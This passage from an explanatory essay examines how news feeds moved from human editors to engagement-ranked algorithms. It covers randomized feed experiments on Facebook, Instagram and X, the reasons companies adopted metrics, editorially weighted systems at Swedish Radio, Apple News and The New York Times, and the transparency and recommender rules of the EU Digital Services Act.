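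The editor probably won in both situations because the software had too little data. It could infer little about a person's tastes from two clicks, while an editor has a fair idea of what most readers want. When a bridge collapses, an editor knows at once that the story belongs at the top of the page, but the software has no clicks on it to learn from yet. Ananya Sen gave this explanation for breaking news in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New research examines algorithms vs editors*, and added that data gives a news organization some advantage but not enough to dominate the market.

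An abstract of *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* reports that personalization also made people's reading less varied. Click totals don't show this, because three clicks on football stories count the same as one each on football, health and the budget. The experiment tested one algorithm on one site that depended on advertising. Like Yahoo's test, it didn't measure the stories' importance or accuracy.

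### Newest-first feeds during the 2020 election

In 2023 Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues published a trial in *Science* comparing engagement ranking with newest-first feeds on Facebook and Instagram. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, around the US presidential election, a random group of participants got newest-first feeds while the rest kept the usual ranking. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) gives the samples as 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, who had all agreed to take part. Meta's researchers collaborated on the study, but the company could reject a design only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds, and the academics had final say over what they published.

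People with newest-first feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there. Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* reports that some of them turned to competitors, spending 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

The feeds improved in some ways and worsened in others. On Facebook, people saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Guess told the political scientist Matt Grossmann that the share from untrustworthy sources almost doubled, though it started below 3% (Grossmann 2023, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*).

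The researchers found no significant change in people's political knowledge, polarization over issues or affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other one.

Related trials from the same project had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a trial that cut content from politically similar sources by about a third in 23,377 people's feeds, with no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. Another trial removed reshared posts. Participants saw less untrustworthy news but also knew less about current events, because reshares had brought them more trustworthy news than untrustworthy news. In July 2026 the project published a trial that removed untrustworthy sources from feeds. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports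 that this didn't measurably change participants' beliefs either, and warns that platforms may use the result to clear themselves of blame.

Guess gave several reasons for caution. Three months is short compared with the decade or more that some people had spent on Facebook, and political news made up only about 6% of their feeds. People also heard about politics from television, podcasts and friends, which the trial did not change.

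In *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (2023), Ravi Iyer and Juliana Schroeder raise a more serious objection. They argue that the worst effects of engagement ranking may come from what it encourages politicians and publishers to produce. Iyer had spent more than four years at Meta working on the social effects of its algorithms. The Polish party that told Facebook it had turned negative to suit the algorithm would have posted the same attacks to people in both groups, so the trial couldn't have detected this effect.

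### The emergency measures

Facebook's ordinary algorithm wasn't running for the whole trial. After the election, Meta made temporary changes to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) count 63 of these "break-glass" changes, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% starting on November 3.

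This matters because Guess and colleagues had found that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the newest-first feed. Readers could easily take that as a finding about Facebook's normal ranking. A rough calculation suggests how much of the gap might remain without the emergency changes. If they lowered the ranked feed's untrustworthy share by 24% throughout the trial, then undoing them gives

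$$\frac{1-0.409}{1-0.24} = \frac{0.591}{0.76} \approx 0.78$$

The ranked feed's share would then still have been about 22% lower than the newest-first feed's, with the gap reduced by nearly half. This calculation is crude because the trial had been running for almost six weeks by November 3 and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. A surge in election falsehoods may also have hidden part of what the changes achieved.

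The dispute also weakens the finding about attitudes. For much of the trial, the comparison group saw feeds ranked by an unusually cautious version of the algorithm, so the trial may have missed harm from the usual version. Courthouse News reports that *Science* published the criticism with an editorial and a response from the original authors. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could change its algorithm to look better while researchers are studying it. They don't show that Meta did so, and the company had an obvious reason to act against false claims about the election.

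### The case for engagement ranking

People consistently use ranked feeds more than newest-first ones, both in the Facebook and Instagram trial and in Twitter's own A/B tests. Adults can close an app at any time, so keeping it open is some evidence of what they want, and a critic who would overrule them needs a good reason.

Newest-first feeds can also heavily favor frequent posters. Suppose someone follows 50 accounts. If 49 of them post once a day and the other posts 51 times, that one account fills 51% of the feed. Iyer and Schroeder point out that a newest-first feed does not penalize "hyper-active attention seekers". The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* adds that such feeds can encourage spammy posting and lead users to switch back to ranked ones.

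*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, a modeling study from October 2026, estimates that newest-first order lowers engagement on average but spreads it more evenly across the accounts people already follow. Newest-first order raised engagement in about a third of the months the study covered.

The case against newest-first order is strong, and Iyer and Schroeder accept it even though they criticize engagement ranking. They also note that the result depends on which posts are eligible. A newest-first feed with only friends' original posts might do much better than one that includes every group and page. Engagement ranking can also beat newest-first order without being the best alternative, since a platform could keep a learned model and train it toward a different goal.

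### What people say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. Between February 11 and 27, 2023, they recruited 806 US users through an online survey platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed, and the researchers gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see similar tweets.

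The researchers report differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers typically vary. If answers followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 would put the average ranked tweet above about 59% of the tweets in the newest-first feed.

| What participants reported | Ranked feed compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
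| Feeling toward the other side after reading a political tweet | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking made people stay longer. They slightly preferred its tweets overall to those in the newest-first feed, but they liked its political tweets less.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of roughly twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

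The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they judged tweets one by one instead of scrolling past them. The third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had selected. Twitter would have had a much larger pool of civil tweets to choose from.

### Why choices and preferences diverge

People can keep scrolling through posts they would rather not have seen. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2022) model this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They treat a user as having two decision-makers, which psychologists call System 1 and System 2. System 1 acts on impulse, and System 2 considers whether something is worth the time.

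A simplified version of the model works like this. A visit begins with $n$ worthwhile posts, and after those run out the rest are a waste of time. System 2 would stop there, but after each post there is a chance $p$ that System 1 scrolls on before System 2 gets a say. The user therefore sees $p/(1-p)$ wasted posts on average. If a worthwhile post is worth 1 and a wasted post costs 1, then

$$\text{posts viewed} = n + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{value to the user} = n - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

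| Version of the feed | $n$ | $p$ | Posts viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More worthwhile posts | 8 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 5 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still to put down | 5 | 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

An A/B test that counts posts viewed would give the same score to the feed with more worthwhile posts and the feed that is harder to put down, even though the first is worth seven times as much to the user. It would give the highest score to the version whose value to the user is −4.

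In the model, System 2 decides whether to open the app. Someone who expects a visit to be worth −4 won't come back, so retention is better evidence of value than time spent, much as sessions per user was for Bing. But many people open apps on impulse, and if System 1 makes that decision, high retention may partly reflect habit.

A small change to a feed can have a large effect on use. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a video platform, where a campaign changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos the average user gets each day. During the campaign week, total use rose by about 2% and use at night by nearly 15%. Some of the gains in engagement lasted for weeks, and the recommendation system had adapted to the change. People may have regretted the late-night viewing the next day, but usage figures alone can't show whether they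 did.

### Giving up engagement to keep users

Platforms have private evidence on how short-term engagement relates to retention. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), Tom Cunningham, Sana Pandey and colleagues collected the public evidence, with help from a workshop of industry and academic experts. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention. This supports the companies' usual defense of such ranking, because people not only stay on these feeds longer but also come back to them.

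They also found that platforms can raise retention further by adding other signals, such as measures of a post's quality and surveys about particular posts. This may lower engagement at first but benefit the platform later, as happened when YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos. So even a company that cares only about keeping its users might have a reason to stop ranking by engagement alone.

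Many companies would struggle to see the benefit of relying less on engagement ranking in their own tests. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that a platform may run thousands of short A/B tests a year, but that most platforms run none for longer than a quarter. Employees' bonuses and promotions may also depend on engagement.

Cunningham and colleagues also noted that ranking changes can alter how often people report experiences such as harassment, but rarely shift broad attitudes enough for a typical experiment to detect. If they are right, it is unsurprising that the 2020 trials found no change in political attitudes.

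### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off, whereas most earlier trials had only switched it off. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited active X users in the United States through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned them to the ranked or newest-first feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% the newest-first feed. In total, 4,965 people completed the study.

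Switching from the newest-first feed to the ranked feed moved people's opinions to the right. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. People who switched were also more likely to share Republican priorities and less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Their party identification and affective polarization did not change. Switching from the ranked feed to the newest-first feed had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

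The researchers recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for some of the participants.

| Share of posts | Newest first | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The ranked feed still had almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, so its slant was more modest than the main result might suggest. But people who switched to it were more likely to start following conservative activists. Those accounts then appeared in their newest-first feeds too, and turning the algorithm off didn't make people unfollow anyone.

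If an algorithm has already influenced whom someone follows, a newest-first feed will keep some of that influence. This may help explain why the 2020 trial on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on attitudes. If so, the trial showed only that removing the algorithm for three months changed little, not that the algorithm had never had an effect.

Sample size alone doesn't explain the asymmetry on X, since the comparison that found no effect had 3,759 people and the one that found an effect had only 1,206. However, those 1,206 people had already chosen the newest-first feed over the default. Gauthier and colleagues got much the same result after adjusting for age, education and similar differences, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may also react to it differently. Most of the data on whether participants kept to their assigned feed was self-reported. The experiment also took place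 in 2023, before X replaced its ranking model and changed the weights.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Experiments that compare whole feeds change many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. They used a language model to score political posts on eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence, and counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four. A browser extension then reordered people's X feeds as they loaded.

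The 1,256 participants were US Democrats and Republicans who used X, recruited in the summer of 2024. After three days with their normal feeds, some had hostile posts moved down for a week in one experiment, while others had extra hostile posts inserted in a second. Control groups kept their feeds unchanged. Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised ratings by 2.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06, and seeing more lowered them by 2.5 points. The intervals only just exclude zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because ratings rose in one experiment and fell in the other.

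Neither change significantly affected time on X, likes or reposts. The study may have been too small to detect modest losses. People who saw fewer hostile posts, for instance, liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer trial, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Five groups got feeds that promoted different kinds of constructive content, and a control group kept the platforms' own ranking. On average, the new feeds narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other party by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on support for political violence. The browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, which probably weakened the effects, since people mostly scroll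 on phones.

Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can sometimes change its ranking to benefit society without losing engagement. That seems right for X, at least on desktop computers.

Users reported slightly worse experiences across the five new feeds. One of the largest drops came from the feed that added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum. That feed was also among the best at reducing polarization, though it didn't measurably improve people's knowledge of the news.

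## Why companies moved to metrics, and where editors kept control

People use engagement-ranked feeds more than newest-first ones, which helps explain why companies kept engagement ranking, but not why they adopted it or why some dismissed their editors without running a comparison. The likely causes are too much material, easily run experiments, advertising, competition, staff targets and the wish to look neutral. Some of these are reasons to let software do the sorting, and others are reasons to make engagement the goal.

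### Too much to sort

Twitter is the strongest evidence that companies moved to metrics because they had too much material for editors to handle. The company said its users were missing important tweets, and no staff of editors could have arranged a separate feed for each user. Yahoo's front page is evidence against this explanation, because software there took over placing only 16 stories.

The volume of posts also can't explain the choice of ranking goal, since a hand-written rule can order a million posts as easily as a learned model. Sag (2024), in *Book Review*, summarizes a related argument from *Computing Taste*, the anthropologist Nick Seaver's book about music recommendation. Seaver thinks "too much music" gave developers a convenient justification for systems that steer listeners as well as help them. Commercial pressure then led developers to talk less about overload and more about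 capturing users.

### From predicted ratings to retention

Seaver (2018), in *Captivating algorithms*, describes how this happened, drawing on fieldwork with American developers between 2011 and 2016. In the mid-1990s, researchers built recommenders to help people find their way around large catalogs. They came to judge these systems by how well they predicted users' ratings, usually with the root mean square error:

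$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - r_i)^2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted rating of item $i$ and $r_i$ is the rating the user gave. If the software predicts 4 and 3 stars for two films and the user gives them 5 and 3, the error is √(1/2), or about 0.71. The measure treats errors on all films alike, so a model can improve its score by predicting more accurately how much a user will dislike films that no one would recommend to them.

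In 2009 Netflix paid $1 million to a team that had cut the error in its predicted ratings by 10%, but it never used the winning algorithm. The algorithm was unwieldy, and Netflix had meanwhile moved from mailing DVDs to streaming, where it wanted subscribers to keep watching and paying. Researchers were also losing faith in the measure. People rated the same film differently on different days, and in surveys, reducing the error beyond a certain point didn't make users more satisfied.

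Streaming services also had logs of everything users played, skipped or abandoned, and developers began to treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction. Seaver thinks this eased a conflict between developers who wanted to help users and business staff who wanted to capture them. The chief scientist of a personalized radio company told Seaver that his job was to make sure the music was "awesome" and that he wanted to get new listeners addicted.

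### Fast experiments

Amazon's shopping-cart test is the best evidence that experiments led companies to adopt metrics, because the result overcame a senior executive's objection. Facebook automated Trending Topics even though earlier tests had reportedly gone badly, which is evidence against that explanation.

Experiments may have mattered most by favoring measures that change quickly. Seaver describes how companies moved from long software development cycles to adjustments they could test every week or even every day. A team that tests weekly will tend to improve whatever changes within a week, such as clicks, even if nobody has decided that it matters most.

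### Advertising and competition

Advertising's influence was most direct in Google's search ads, because Google earned money only when someone clicked. The connection is looser on social feeds. The Knight First Amendment Institute's paper on feed design argues that platforms rank posts according to how they sell ads. Video sites usually charge for views, so they want people to stay longer. Facebook and Twitter more often charge for actions such as clicks and purchases, so they want people to interact.

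This fits YouTube's watch time and Facebook's points for comments, but it is an outside inference, and internal accounts are more complicated. Facebook's staff worried that people who had stopped posting might eventually leave. YouTube's Cristos Goodrow expected watch time to reduce ad revenue at first and raise it later.

Netflix is the main evidence that advertising doesn't fully explain the shift to metrics, because it moved toward viewing time and retention while relying on subscriptions for revenue. The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that subscriptions reward a service for lasting value, because people have to keep finding it worth the money. That is probably right but incomplete, since a subscriber who stays out of habit pays the same fee as one who values the service.

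The best evidence for competition as a cause is the 2020 trial in which people with newest-first feeds spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. It shows what a platform risks by giving up engagement ranking while its rivals keep it, but not that this fear led any platform to adopt it. Fredric Karén, editor-in-chief of the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, did give competition as a reason, writing that newsrooms had to become "more data-driven" to compete. Google, however, had no close rival in search in 2019, and its own forecasts were enough to make it declare a code yellow over search revenue.

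### Targets and bonuses

The Knight-Georgetown Institute says that many platforms tie employees' bonuses and promotions to growth in engagement, but it names none. There is better evidence from publishing. For *The Traffic Factories* (2015), the sociologist Caitlin Petre studied The New York Times and Gawker Media, a group of blogs. Both used Chartbeat, a service that shows editors how many people are reading each story.

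Gawker paid bonuses based on its sites' unique visitors, ranked writers publicly by traffic and displayed its most-read stories on a screen called the Big Board. Many writers found the traffic pressure stressful, though they generally didn't think it limited their editorial freedom. The Times restricted reporters' access to the figures, and when editors used them, they mostly did so to support decisions they had already made. The contrast shows that a newsroom could buy the software without having to follow its numbers, but it can't show how much the bonuses themselves mattered, because Petre picked two newsrooms with opposite reputations.

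The sociologist Angèle Christin reached a similar conclusion in *Metrics at Work* (2020), which drew on four years of fieldwork and more than a hundred interviews in American and French web newsrooms. Christin found that editors at a New York site based important decisions on clicks, while staff writers were relatively unconcerned. At the Paris site, editors had mixed feelings about the numbers, but writers fixated on them. Both newsrooms used the same software, according to USApp's *Book Review* (2021).

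YouTube's history suggests that targets often reinforce a metric the company has already chosen. YouTube switched to watch time before it set its goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, so the goal can't have caused the switch, but it made the metric much harder to question.

### Looking neutral

Trending Topics is also the best evidence that companies automated for the sake of neutrality, because Facebook said complaints of bias had made it automate sooner. Gillespie (2014), in *The Relevance of Algorithms*, uses the phrase "promise of algorithmic objectivity" for the way companies cite the technical nature of their algorithms as assurance of impartiality, even when people object.

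The Tow Center, a journalism research center at Columbia University, concluded in 2017 that platforms had avoided human editing because it cost money and might look biased. It also thought they had wanted to avoid the responsibilities and liabilities of publishers. This is the center's interpretation of their motives. Apple, by contrast, hired journalists and advertised that it had.

In the table below, a cause is "stated" if the company or someone who worked there gave it as a reason for adopting or keeping a system. It is "inferred" if it fits the circumstances or if outsiders suggested it.

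| Case | Volume | Tests | Advertising | Competition | Staff targets | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's recommendations | Inferred | Stated | | | | |
| Yahoo's front page | | Stated | Inferred | | | |
| Google's search ads | | | Stated | Inferred | | |
| YouTube | Inferred | | Stated | | Stated | Inferred |
| Facebook's main feed | Stated | | Inferred | Inferred | Stated | |
| Facebook's Trending Topics | Stated | | | | | Stated |
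| Twitter's 2016 timeline | Stated | | Inferred | | | |

Companies readily cited the volume of content in public, since it makes ranking sound like a service. Much of the evidence about revenue and targets came out later, through leaks, court exhibits and former staff, so an empty cell in the table may only mean that the evidence hasn't been published.

Companies most likely automated ranking because they had too much material to sort by hand, and chose engagement as the goal because plentiful logs and fast experiments made it the easiest to optimize. Advertising revenue then probably gave them a reason not to look for a better goal. If this explanation is right, an organization with too much material but little need for advertising would automate the sorting but choose a different goal.

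### Swedish Radio's news values

Swedish Radio, the national public broadcaster, did roughly that. It produces hundreds of news stories a day for around 40 playlists and websites, which editors used to arrange by hand. Zachrison (2020), in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*, explains what replaced this work. Before a story goes out, an editor rates three things:

- its magnitude, from "light" through "standard" and "large" to "extraordinary"
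- its public service value, such as whether the reporter went to the scene, or found people affected by the news or communities that journalists rarely cover
- its life span, which is short for a traffic jam and long for an investigation

Software uses the ratings to calculate a score, which determines the story's position and starts falling as soon as the story is published. Clicks don't affect the score. In Zachrison's example, a strong story might start with 25 points. If it lost 3 points an hour (an invented rate), it would have 13 after four hours and would rank below a new, routine story that started with 15.

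Zachrison told the Hamburg Media School's *Fünf Fragen an Olle Zachrison* that editors who dislike the resulting order can change a story's ratings and refresh it. He said volume was one reason for automating, because serving each listener a relevant mix by hand would take "a million editors".

By September 2020, the broadcaster's 26 local newsrooms were letting the software order their stories. The main problem was that editors rated most stories "standard". Stories with the same ratings start with the same score and lose points at the same rate, so the software can only list them newest first.

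The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024) reports that, in an analysis of 32,600 clips, stories that scored high on both news value and public service value had 30% to 40% more listening. The software also gives these stories better positions, so the result doesn't prove that listeners prefer them.

Gillespie contrasts an editorial logic, which relies on the choices of trained experts, with an algorithmic logic, which relies on a procedure. People design the procedure either to stand in for human judgment or to find patterns in what users do. Swedish Radio's procedure stands in for its editors' judgment, while Facebook's mostly finds patterns. Both are algorithmic in Gillespie's sense, but they would order the same stories very differently.

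The ratings also changed the journalism. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), an ethnography of the broadcaster from 2018 to 2023, found that reporters spent less time at their desks and experimented more with sound that conveyed a place. It attributes the system's main effects on the organization to the rating categories and the data they gave managers, rather than to the sorting. An earlier study, *Managing Public Service*, found that managers used the project to generate data about journalists' work.

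Reporters therefore adapted to the score, as publishers adapted to Facebook's points, but in a direction their managers had chosen and could defend. The score could also reward a reporter for adding street noise to a story that didn't need it. Advertising played no part in this, which suggests that managers will find uses for data on their staff however their organization is funded.

### Apple News

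Apple announced in 2015 that people would pick the top stories in its news app. By 2018 the editor-in-chief, Lauren Kern, led about 30 former journalists in four cities, according to The Irish Times' *The journalists making the calls behind the Apple News app*. They chose five lead stories at a time and usually changed the lineup at least five times a day. The app had roughly 90 million regular readers.

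Kern's team passed over an ABC News report about Michael Flynn, Donald Trump's former national security adviser, that spread widely elsewhere before ABC retracted it. When asked why, Kern said that some stories don't "pass the smell test". That explanation is no better than some Mr. Gates gave, though the decision was right.

Software couldn't reorder the five lead stories, but it picked five "trending" ones below them and filled the rest of the app according to the topics and sources each reader followed. Apple's editors thus kept control of the part that was the same for every reader. Apple could also ignore clicks more easily than Facebook could. Eddy Cue, who ran its services, conceded that the company was neither very good at advertising nor very interested in it.

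In Apple News, editors chose one list of stories and software chose another, the trending list, so Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019) could compare the two in *Auditing News Curation Systems*. Between March and May 2019, the three most common sources supplied 23.7% of the editors' stories and 45.2% of the trending ones. The trending list also had more soft news, such as items about celebrities. It showed very little personalization, so that can't explain the difference. The audit might overstate the contrast between editors and software in general, since Apple's editors could leave out celebrity news knowing that the trending list would carry it.

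Openly choosing stories by editorial judgment eventually brought political trouble. In February 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, the US consumer protection and competition agency, wrote to Apple about reports that its news app boosted left-wing sources and suppressed right-wing ones. Bloomberg Law's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Questioned by FTC Chair Over News Curation* (2026) quotes him urging a "comprehensive review" of whether the selection matched what Apple had told its customers. The letter was a warning, not a finding that Apple had broken the law. That December, *MRC President David Bozell Urges FTC Chairman to Investigate Apple News* (Cornelio, 2026) reported that the head of the Media Research Center, a conservative campaign group, was pressing for an investigation.

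These complaints show why a company might prefer to attribute its story choices to an algorithm, but automation hasn't protected companies much from accusations of bias. Conservatives had also accused Google, Facebook and Twitter of bias while those companies relied mainly on algorithms. Ferguson's legal argument covers any news feed that secretly favors one side, whether people or software choose the stories.

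### The New York Times's home page

The New York Times publishes more than 250 stories a day and has room for 50 to 60 on its home page. By October 2024, algorithms helped arrange nearly half of that page, according to Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024). Editors either pick the pool of stories for each section or write the rules that select them. A contextual bandit, the kind of algorithm Yahoo tested on its front page, then ranks the pool by how likely each reader is to engage with each story.

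The Times can combine this ranking with a measure of importance. Sometimes editors rank the stories themselves, and sometimes software estimates a story's importance from how long editors have kept it in prominent positions. Editors can also pin a story to the top for everyone, or boost it so that it starts at the top and sinks at a rate they set.

The newsroom was uneasy about stories that few people would click, so the engineers added a guaranteed minimum number of showings before the algorithm takes over. This puts a price on editorial judgment. Suppose a story on water policy gets clicks from 1% of the people who see it, and the story it displaces would get 3%. A minimum of 10,000 showings then costs

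$$10{,}000 \times (0.03 - 0.01) = 200 \text{ clicks}$$

Editors and engineers set the real minimums together, using A/B tests to see how much engagement they lose.

In the spring of 2024, the Times made the algorithm permanent in its features section, near the top of the page. Editors had to make a third fewer daily updates there, and engagement rose. The Times can probably accept some lost clicks more easily than a site that depends on advertising, since it describes its strategy as making journalism "so good that it's worth paying for". When Petre studied the newsroom, it withheld traffic figures from its reporters. Less than a decade later, it was ranking stories partly by predicted engagement despite its focus on subscriptions, though editors could still overrule the ranking.

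## What could no longer be explained, and efforts to restore it

Editors at The New York Times can pin a story to the top of the home page and explain why. On most large platforms, few people can say why an item ranked where it did. Different people lost the ability, at different times, to tell which inputs counted, what the ordering was meant to achieve, or why a particular item came out on top.

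| System | Who lost out | When | What became hard to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search ads | Advertisers | 2002 | Where a given bid would place an ad |
| Facebook's main feed | Facebook's engineers | About 2011 | How a post's score added up |
| Google web search | Google's engineers | From 2015 | Why a learned signal favored one page over another |
| Twitter's timeline | Users | 2016 | Why a particular tweet was at the top |
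| MSN | Publishers | From 2020 | Why a site gained or lost readers |
| X's main feed | X's engineers | By 2026 | Which parts of a user's history counted |

Outsiders usually knew less than insiders about a company's ranking system from the start, as was the case with Google's web ranking formula and Facebook's EdgeRank.

Regulators aren't in the table because they had no comparable access to lose. No official had a right to see Mr. Gates's notes. But his front page was the same in all 30,000 households, so anyone could buy a copy and complain about it. When every user gets a different feed, an official who wants to know what people saw generally has to ask the platform.

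Some of what publishers and creators can't explain couldn't be explained before learned ranking either, because chance plays a large part in how posts spread from person to person. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites a 2016 study that tried to predict how many retweets a tweet would get. The study's best model explained no more than half of the variation, and did hardly better than a model that ignored what the tweet said.

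Chance also makes it hard for creators to tell whether a post did badly because the platform demoted it. In Narayanan's simulation of a post spreading through a network, making each user 10% less likely to see the post barely changed its reach, but making them 20% less likely cut it to a tenth.

In one respect, the purpose of the ranking became easier to find out, because companies wrote their objectives down as numbers and kept records of their experiments. Facebook could set the weight of an angry reaction to zero and measure the effect on misinformation, while nobody could rerun a week of Mr. Gates's choices without his dislike of Truman's economics. Investigators can audit such records far more thoroughly than an editor's instinct. But the companies kept them private, and the public learned about Facebook's weights from a leak and about Google's code yellow from a court case.

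### Stating the main parameters

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, requires platforms to explain how they rank content. Under Article 27, their terms and conditions must set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

A platform can describe its parameters truthfully and still reveal little about the order of posts. In the earlier example, posts A and B swap places when the weight on a comment passes 2. The statement "We predict whether you will click or comment, and we count comments more because they take more effort" is true both at a weight of 1.5, when A ranks first, and at 5, when B does.

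Neither Meta's nor X's disclosures let readers work out why a particular post appeared. Meta's system descriptions give more information about the inputs to ranking but omit the weights. X published its weights, so readers can learn more about what its ranking is meant to promote, but it withheld the predictions that the weights are applied to.

In June 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress. The company agreed to explain in plain language how it recommends products and to let users opt out of personalization. In *Lessons From AliExpress' Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*, Chapman (2025) called this a good start but argued that AliExpress should disclose every category of input and its weight. That would close the gap in the example of A and B, but it would also help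 sellers game the ranking, which is the reason Google gave for keeping its spam scores secret.

A separate EU law, the P2B Regulation, covers publishers and sellers. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Article 5 of the regulation requires transparency about rankings purely for the benefit of business users. But a general description of how rankings work wouldn't explain why a site like Gadget Review lost most of its traffic overnight.

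### What regulators can demand

The DSA gives regulators more access to information about recommender systems than it gives users. Under Article 40, the Commission or a national regulator can require a very large platform to explain the design, logic and testing of these systems. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit, and Article 34 requires a yearly assessment of the risks the service creates, including those from its recommender (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022).

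The risk assessments have been disappointing so far. In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) compared Meta's and TikTok's assessments with internal documents disclosed in American lawsuits over harm to children. The companies had detailed data on compulsive and late-night use, but their European reports omitted most of it and described safety measures without showing whether they worked. The first of these cases in a coordinated California proceeding reached trial in early 2026, after Snap and TikTok had settled. Whatever the juries decide, the documents have been useful for understanding how the platforms work, but they are a partial selection because many come from the plaintiffs' filings and expert reports.

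Companies can now be fined for not examining their own recommenders closely enough. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) reports that AliExpress was penalized partly for failing to adequately assess how its recommendation and advertising systems spread illegal products. The company reportedly plans to appeal. Its plain-language explanations of recommendations wouldn't have prevented the problem, because a shopper can understand why the site recommended a toaster without knowing that the toaster is unsafe.

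The European Commission has also begun to question what the feeds are designed to do. In November 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's main feed can trap people in "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness or body image, because the feed recommends more of whatever they interact with (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). A similar inquiry into Facebook and Instagram is continuing, according to Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*.

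### Switching the profile off

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. Profiling here means automatically personalizing what people see using patterns in their data or behavior. Many platforms comply by offering a newest-first feed, which anyone can understand. But the article also allows ranking by engagement, as long as it doesn't use profiling. For example, a video site could show everyone in a country the clips with the most views.

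The main court case so far is about how easily people can use a feed without profiling. Facebook and Instagram offered such feeds but returned users to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued, and on October 2, 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice. The judges reasoned that someone who moves between sections of an app hasn't deliberately chosen to go back to profiling, and that having to choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue". The court also ordered Meta to make the option easier to find in several parts of both apps.

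Fabbri (2026) writes in *Ineffective by design* that Meta told the court the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Meta made them for most Dutch users on January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling. The engineering was evidently easier than Meta had suggested, though about 4% of users had to wait longer while the company fixed bugs.

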